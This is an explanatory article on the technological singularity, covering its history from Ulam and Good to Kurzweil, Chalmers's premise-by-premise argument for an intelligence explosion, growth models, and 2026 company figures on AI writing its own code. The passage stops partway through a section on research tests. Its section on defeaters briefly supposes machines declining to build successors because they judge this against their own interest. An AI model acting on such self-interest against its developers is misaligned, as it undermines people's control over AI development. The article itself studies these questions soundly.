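# The technological singularity in corporate and regulatory discussion of AI risk

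## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point in the future after which machine intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or control. The usual argument is that people invent technology by thinking, so a machine that thinks better than people could invent better technology, including even better thinking machines. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 2000s. By 2026 the leaders of several AI companies were using the word to describe the present day, while lawmakers mostly wrote about narrower dangers.

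People have used the word "singularity" in so many senses that it is hard to argue about. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe a usage that covers any event or phase that radically changes human civilization, with possible causes including AI, robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings in the literature and noted that some critics want to abandon the term. Much of the confusion goes back to the beginning, because the four authors whom later writers keep quoting did not mean the same thing.

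### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of the singularity began with a sentence in an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Von Neumann was a fellow mathematician who had helped create game theory and had worked on early electronic computers. Ulam briefly mentioned a conversation about how accelerating technology and changes in the way people live gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not date the conversation, give its exact words, or make quite clear who said what. His account of it does not mention thinking machines, and the sentence just before it is about von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science.

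The idea that machines would surpass human intelligence came from elsewhere. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, expected in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (reprinted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and humans had existed for only about a million of those years, so he reasoned that the hard part was probably building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but matching the infant Newton would add only a small percentage to that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it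 worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, meaning progress far faster than any science had yet seen, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers later broke this reasoning into premises. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile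 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so it was not mainly a warning.

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) combined Ulam's term with Good's mechanism. Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University, presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches". He listed four routes to such intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human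 brain. He argued that superhuman minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still better minds in still less time. At that point "our models must be discarded". The closest comparison he found was the rise of humans among the animals.

Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He also described how it might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers then believed, machines might fall short of the brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress would level off before machines caught up.

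Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster, returned to the idea of accelerating technological change in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He described the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He argued from long-run trends that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. In his account, people merge with their machines and become smarter along with them, so only "unenhanced" humans would perceive a break in history. Vinge had also considered such a merger, but he was much less sure that it would be safe.

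Kurzweil's versions of the earlier authors differ slightly from the originals. He presents Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann as von Neumann's own words, and he ends his quotation from Good just before the condition that the machine be docile. Sandberg ends the quotation at the same point.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value grows without limit. For example, 1/x grows larger than any given number as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero.

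Growth can do the same thing on a calendar. Sandberg discusses an equation from economics for the growth of knowledge:

X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge at time t, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, so knowledge doubles at regular intervals but never becomes infinite. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite on a particular date. For example, with a starting stock of 1 and a g of 0.02 a year, the stock doubles about every 35 years if φ = 1. If φ = 2, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the stock becomes infinite after 50 years.

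Hardly anyone expects knowledge to become literally infinite, and many economists choose equations that rule it out. Sandberg thinks they are too quick to do so, because a model can fit the present well even if it breaks down before the date at which it predicts infinity. He quotes the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who interpret such a date as a sign of an abrupt change in how the system behaves, like water starting to boil. He also complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, because they wrongly assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one.

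Kurzweil avoids the problem by saying explicitly that his growth rates stay finite but become so high that the curve looks vertical. He also places the present near the "knee" of an exponential curve, the stage where it turns sharply upwards. But an exponential curve has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale at which it is drawn. Dating the singularity therefore requires a criterion other than exponential growth, such as the moment when machines match human intelligence.

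In physics, a singularity is the point at the centre of a black hole where, in theory, the remnant of a collapsed massive star has shrunk to zero volume and infinite density. Around it is the event horizon, a surface from within which no light escapes, so nobody outside can see what happens inside. The idea of a technological singularity borrows at least as much from the horizon as from the central point. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he took from mathematics the idea of losing some regularity, which doesn't require anything to become infinite, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know.

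### Three meanings that come apart

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, sorted the uses of "singularity" into three groups: accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion. Most of Sandberg's nine meanings fall into the same groups. Each of the three ideas has a modest version and a strong one, and each can be true while the other two are false.

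Accelerating change is the claim that technology as a whole advances faster over the centuries because better tools make the next tools quicker to build. In its strong version, the pace follows a smooth curve that forecasters can use to predict when future inventions will arrive. The early Internet is a small example. Kurzweil recounts that it had only tens of thousands of nodes, or servers, in the mid-1980s, but the number was doubling every year, which pointed to tens of millions ten years later. The yearly additions kept growing, but anybody who knew the doubling time could forecast them, so there was no horizon beyond which prediction failed. The growth also didn't involve machines designing cleverer machines.

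The horizon is a claim about what people can know. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, a person has to play as well as it does. The strong version extends this to history and holds that the future is absolutely unpredictable once minds above the human level arrive. This kind of horizon does not require machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate. In a model that Sandberg calls "linear takeover", human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises by the same amount every year, Y(t) = a + bt. Even if human engineers do all the work and no machine improves itself, machines reach the human level at time (X − a)/b, and from then on people cannot predict the machines' choices. The crossing might surprise people, because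 they notice differences in intelligence near their own level much more readily than differences far below it.

The strong version goes too far. Someone who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat a club player. Bostrom (1997), a philosopher, pointed out in an email discussion that a horizon exists only relative to an observer. Anyone who finds a way to make a meaningful prediction about what comes after has no horizon, however fast the change and however tight the feedback.

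An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvement in which each generation of AI builds a better one, at a rising pace. Yudkowsky compares the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process accelerates until it reaches physical limits. An explosion could in principle happen without faster progress in other fields or an unpredictable future. For example, in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, an AI program might write a better program in twelve months, which writes a better one in six, which writes another in three. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls this a software explosion, in which better software keeps AI progress accelerating without better chips. Suppose also that the engineers know in advance how good any program on those chips can get,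 that the run stops there, and that the programs only prove theorems. Medicine, transport and energy would keep improving at their old steady pace, and it would be easy to forecast that the programs would prove more theorems. This case is contrived, since most people who expect an explosion also expect it to affect everything else, but that wider effect is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

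Yudkowsky complained that the modest versions support one another while the strong ones conflict. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the state of technology in 2099. This forecast contradicts both the strong horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion, in which smarter designers would have made progress faster than Moore's law long before then. A chart of falling computing costs is decent evidence for acceleration but very weak evidence that an AI can build a better AI.

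Bostrom had stopped using the word "singularity" by the time he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). He explained that it had too many meanings and was too strongly associated with techno-utopian ideas, and that he was interested in the intelligence explosion and the prospect of superintelligence.

### Machines, companies and risks

Bostrom's replacement terms are now standard, along with several newer ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Bostrom describes machines that match people in general intelligence as having common sense and the ability to learn, reason and plan effectively across many fields. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Vinge pointed out in 1993 that speed alone might not produce superintelligence, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed might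 not reach one human insight even after a thousand years of dog life.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, whereas AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. RSI can happen at a steady pace. If an AI produces a somewhat better successor every year for decades, people may have ample time to inspect each generation. RSI becomes an intelligence explosion only if the intervals between generations shrink or the gains from each one grow.

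A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable current AI models, so the companies that qualify change as the technology advances. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Near-term harm is damage that AI already does or could do with its current abilities, such as bias in hiring, fraud or unsafe medical advice.

### One fact in two frames

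A speaker's choice between "singularity" and one of these plainer terms affects what listeners think the issue is. Communication scholars call this framing. Robert Entman, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that framing means selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out, and that people can use it to define a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single speech or news story may include only some of these.

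Suppose a company announces that AI wrote most of the software it produced last year. Two commentators believe the announcement and write about it.

| | As a sign of the singularity | As ordinary product safety |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People may lose the ability to direct machines that design machines | Customers may receive faulty software |
| Cause | AI writes the code for the next, better AI | Managers release code faster than staff can review it |
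| Judgement | The company is gambling with everyone's future | The company is careless with its customers |
| Remedy | Limits on letting AI develop its own successors | Testing before release, and liability for damage |

The word "singularity" does not by itself determine what goes in the left-hand column. An admirer of Kurzweil could read the same announcement, name the slowness of the human brain as the problem, praise the company for overcoming it, and recommend more investment. Good's 1965 paper opens by calling for the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which would fit this version well.

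The announcement alone is weak evidence for either commentator's view. "Most of its software" might mean web pages and billing systems, which don't make the next AI more capable. To support the singularity account, there would have to be evidence that AI-written code is improving the company's AI models, and that each new generation arrives sooner or brings a larger gain than the one before. Testing the product-safety account requires counting the faults that reached customers and comparing them with the faults in code that people wrote.

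## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's case for an intelligence explosion took him only a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote it out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. He distinguishes three levels of machine. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

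1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence is coming. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, so he claims much less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. Each line of the argument also carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would count. Running out of good ideas would not, because then the systems would lack the capacity. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater.

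### Human-level AI and the step beyond it

Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts follow laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

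Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thinking. Chalmers answers that on both their accounts the brain is still some kind of mechanical system, and engineers could build other systems of that kind. John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a perfect imitation of a person might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He sees little evidence for the remaining objection, that nonphysical processes steer the brain and nobody could copy them.

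In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The sceptics discussed here don't contest the premise that human-level AI will be built. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. Both dispute the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow.

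The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same drawback, since copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning, which companies use to build AI today, looks more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

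Walsh quoted Chalmers's sentence about improving the learning algorithm and objected that it confuses being good at a task with being able to make oneself better at it. A system might learn to prove mathematical identities without being able to improve the algorithm by which it learned. Similarly, most people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Walsh added that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, while every improvement to deep learning itself had come from human researchers.

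That last observation is out of date, though Walsh's distinction between the two abilities still stands. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithmic improvements which cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. The gain is small, but it is the kind of contribution that Walsh said machines had not made.

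*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) responds to each of Walsh's arguments. Yampolskiy answers this objection by saying that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people in every field, including AI research. That is true of superintelligence, but the argument for an intelligence explosion is meant to establish that machines will get that far, and a machine partway there might be brilliant at many things but mediocre at designing AI. Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections.

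Walsh also asks why a runaway should begin at the human level, and whether that means the level of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. In his view, assuming that people are intelligent enough to start the process assumes the conclusion. Yampolskiy replies that the human level is special because a person with unlimited time and paper could compute anything that a computer can. But a laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and laptops have not started improving themselves, so if there is a tipping point, it must be something other than this ability.

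### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues from AI+ to superintelligence by a form of mathematical induction. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some margin. Because it is more intelligent, it can design a better machine than they could, so it builds one that exceeds its own intelligence by at least the same margin. Each new machine does the same, and after enough generations the result is superintelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

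The induction does not establish a timescale. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month, or about half a century at one a year. Chalmers's "soon after" rests on a separate assumption, that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

The whole sequence depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and suggests how it might fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might produce only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above its starting point.

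Chalmers thinks the opposite is more likely. He writes that even among people, relatively small differences in design ability seem to make a very large difference to what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad finds two faults with the example. First, it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that proportionality held in Turing's day and still deny that it will hold through dozens of generations of self-improvement. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. It is also unclear whether the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or whether the machines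 he designed could design anything themselves. The example shows that talent matters a great deal, but it is weak evidence that each generation's gain will match the last.

Chalmers has a weaker version of the proportionality premise that is easier to defend. It has to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. He also shows that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability. This is a better answer to Walsh than Yampolskiy's, because it directly concerns the ability to design AI. How strongly gains in that ability lead to further gains is still an empirical question.

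In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. Economists have since studied much the same question using growth equations.

### A growth model

A simple model has the same form as the equation for the growth of knowledge in the previous section:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here I is the capability of AI, t is time in years, c sets the overall pace, and p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. Doubling capability multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p. With p = 1, the speed also doubles, which is roughly the proportionality thesis. With p = 0.5, it rises by about 41%, and with p = 1.5, it nearly triples.

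Let I = 1 at the start and c = 1 per year. Unless p is exactly 1, the solution is:

I(t) = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p))

For p = 0.5, I is (1 + t/2)², which reaches 36 after ten years. For p = 1, I grows exponentially as e^t. For p = 1.5, I is 1/(1 − t/2)², which grows without limit as t approaches 2.

| p | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
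| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | no value |

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general rule. If capability grows at least as fast as the equation with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than time I(0)^(1−p)/(c(p − 1)), where I(0) is the starting level. With the numbers used here, that is year two. If p is 1 or less and c stays bounded, capability cannot become infinite in finite time.

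When p is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it, so the infinite value, as in Sandberg's equation, is not a literal forecast. When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. Most of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is therefore about how large p is and what limits it.

It would be hard to tell from the first year of data whether p is 0.9 or 1.1. Capability first doubles after 8.6 months if p = 0.9 and after 8.0 months if p = 1.1. After ten years, however, capability is 1,024 times its starting level in the first case and infinite in the second.

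The argument depends on the pace of growth as well as the shape of the growth curve. Thorstad points out that at exponential growth of 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates of an explosion have therefore assumed faster-than-exponential growth. Thorstad cites a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

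A harder problem is that p depends on how people measure capability, so a claim about p means little without a stated scale. Chalmers and Walsh both note that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which changes p from 1 to 0 without any change in the machines. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from how the rate of improvement on benchmarks changes as scores rise, but the estimate would still depend on how the benchmarks are scored.

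### What might hold p down

Walsh argues that a system could keep improving itself forever without reaching superintelligence, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. If its intelligence starts at 1 and each generation gains half as much as the one before (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the total approaches 2 but never exceeds it. He thinks AI research has tended to follow this pattern, with quick early progress followed by great difficulty.

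Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains do not always add up to a finite total. The sum of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, eventually passes any number. He is right, so diminishing returns alone do not prove a ceiling. But the harmonic series grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10. If gains followed it and every generation took equally long, progress would keep slowing instead of exploding. Yampolskiy also suggests, without giving evidence, that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as the system improves, in which case returns would not diminish at all.

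Walsh also argues that intelligence may have limits, and that these may not be far above the human level. Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be so far above it that people would still see an explosion, but neither of them can say where the limits are.

Thorstad makes the most detailed case against the growth that an explosion requires. He first argues that such sustained growth would be extraordinary, so its advocates need strong evidence for it and can't just show that it is possible. He uses world population as a cautionary example. It had been growing faster than exponentially, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

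Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers find more of them. A billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it would affect machine researchers as well as human ones.

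This evidence lowers p but does not show that p is below 1. The figures measure how much a fixed amount of research achieves, whereas in an intelligence explosion better AI would supply more and better researchers. Moore's law lasted for decades despite falling research productivity because research effort kept growing. An intelligence explosion would likewise depend on whether AI can add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

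A bottleneck could prevent that. Thorstad notes that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how this could produce a "growth spurt". Progress might accelerate for a while as AI rapidly improves one kind of algorithm, then stall because another kind, which AI cannot improve, has become the main constraint. In the simple model's terms, p would start above 1 and later fall below it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly note in their survey of self-improving AI, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

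Thorstad's remaining arguments concern physical limits and the relation between computing power and intelligence. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He also cites research finding that exponential increases in computing power had brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess result again depends on the scale used, which weakens it as an objection. A 400-point lead in the Elo rating system means odds of about ten to one for the stronger player, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

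### Growth without more chips

Chip factories take years to build, so a fast explosion would have to come mostly from better software. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that such an explosion could begin once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. They looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past and concluded that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

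They also consider two bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They think there may be ways around both. For example, better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so each generation might need less time and computing power to test the next. The process could continue this way, but past gains do not guarantee that the savings will keep up with the need for larger experiments.

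Whitfill and Wu study the experiments more closely. They write the rate at which algorithms improve as:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. F is research effort, which combines thinking with computing power for experiments. The exponent φ captures whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ captures how much extra effort helps. Suppose AI has replaced human researchers, so better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips.

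If good thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, research effort grows along with A, and the p of the simple model is φ + λ. If research needs both thinking and experiments, the available chips limit effort, and p falls to φ. For example, with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7, a starting capability of 1 and an initial pace of 1 per year, p = 1.2 and capability becomes infinite after five years if thinking can replace experiments. If it cannot, p = 0.5 and capability reaches 36 after ten years.

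Whitfill and Wu tested which case is closer to the truth using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They examined how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. A result above 1 would mean that the two can largely replace each other, and a result below 1 that each needs the other. Their basic model gave 2.58. A second model, which counts experiments at the scale of the largest current systems, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

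So the same data support opposite conclusions. Computing power became much cheaper, but the largest systems grew so quickly that an experiment at full scale became more expensive. The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they show how little outsiders know about how AI companies divide their computing between research and training.

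Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions another common assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

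An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in both capability and efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit progress. Capability gains alone would spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks without increasing the number of AI researchers. Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its return on research, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate for efficiency, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and sustained acceleration requires more than 2.

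Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its results do not answer the question Whitfill and Wu raised. Including these shortages could only make an explosion harder to achieve.

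Other estimates of the return on software research fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's list includes 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, while Eth and Davidson give a range from 1 to 4. Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and estimate that the current feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger. Together, these results make a software explosion a serious possibility but are much too imprecise to show that one will happen.

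### Superhuman ability in one field

Even if one ability did explode, others might not increase with it, a problem Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Systems could get repeatedly better at programming without getting much better at solving social problems, waging war or making peace. He suspects that enough abilities are correlated to make any explosion an interesting one, but he regards the question as open.

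If the mathematical proofs that AI systems wrote between October and December 2026 include results that the best mathematicians could not prove, those systems have surpassed them in at least one demanding field. That counts against the idea that human intelligence is close to a ceiling. The proofs do not determine p, the effect of an AI system's capability on the speed of further improvement, because they show only how capable a system is at one moment. Estimating p would require comparing successive generations of AI and separating the effect of better AI from that of more chips and staff. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, whereas testing a new training method may take months of costly experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress could accelerate in mathematics, programming and other easily checked work while lagging elsewhere.

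### Defeaters

Chalmers thought the most serious obstacle was that people or machines might have the capacity to create superintelligence but not use it. For example, a war or a shortage of energy or money could stop them from using it. He noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but expected there to be enough energy for many generations of machines.

He considers motivational defeaters more likely. People might lose the desire to build such machines as the prospect came closer, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also decline to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because they concluded that successors would not be in their interest. A single machine that strongly wanted to create more intelligent ones could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but other advanced machines might be able to stop it if it came later.

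Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might prevent the development of advanced AI. They agreed that the United States would probably not block the research, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power developed the technology first.

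## Recursive self-improvement as something companies measure

Whether AI progress can become self-reinforcing depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. For decades nobody could observe this, but AI companies now use their own models to build new ones, and some have published figures on the results. The figures are easy to misread because "AI that improves AI" can describe at least four situations.

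| Stage | What people do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Carry out the research, with AI doing parts of it | Researchers finish the same work sooner with AI than without it |
| Directed research | Choose the problems and judge the results | AI carries out most projects to the standard of a good researcher |
| Autonomous succession | Nothing essential | AI designs and trains a more capable successor without help |
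| Compounding gains | Anything from most of the work to none | New generations arrive ever sooner, or bring ever larger gains, because earlier ones did more of the work |

Autonomous succession is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Gains could start to compound before then, while people still choose every research direction, as long as each better model lets them do more work. Autonomous succession could also happen without compounding. Liu and colleagues distinguish the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes, from the system it changes. A fixed improver can keep producing better systems without getting any better at improving them. For example, a model might train a successor that writes better legal briefs but is no better at training models.

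### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed company figures. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, the company's research and early-warning arm. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. A more detailed passage compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 alone, which is a cleaner baseline because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 but was already climbing in 2025.

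The two figures seem hard to reconcile. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80% of them, 160 lines remain, which is more than the engineer's entire output in 2024. People probably don't type more code now than they did before they had Claude. Anthropic explains that the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code, and that its records of what Claude wrote have gaps. Line counts are evidently a rough measure of who is doing the work.

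They are an even less reliable guide to research progress. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful because they made the service more reliable, but they did not make the model more capable.

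Writing code is also only part of research. If it took half of a team's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the team as a whole would work only about 1.8 times as fast, because deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results would take as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

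Critics found the code figures unimpressive. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University argued that they show a helpful technology, not "a great leap", in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. "They're flirting with the idea of the singularity," he said of Anthropic. He expects progress to continue but does not know whether it will speed up. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic published the figures and called for an option to slow AI development days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

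That timing is a good reason to check the figures, though it does not make them wrong. Giansiracusa is right that a larger share of AI-written code does not prove a great leap. But Anthropic also published tests of research ability, which are better evidence.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so its real training runs have not become 52 times faster. The exercise does show that Claude outperforms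 skilled people when someone else has set the goal and success can be measured by running time.

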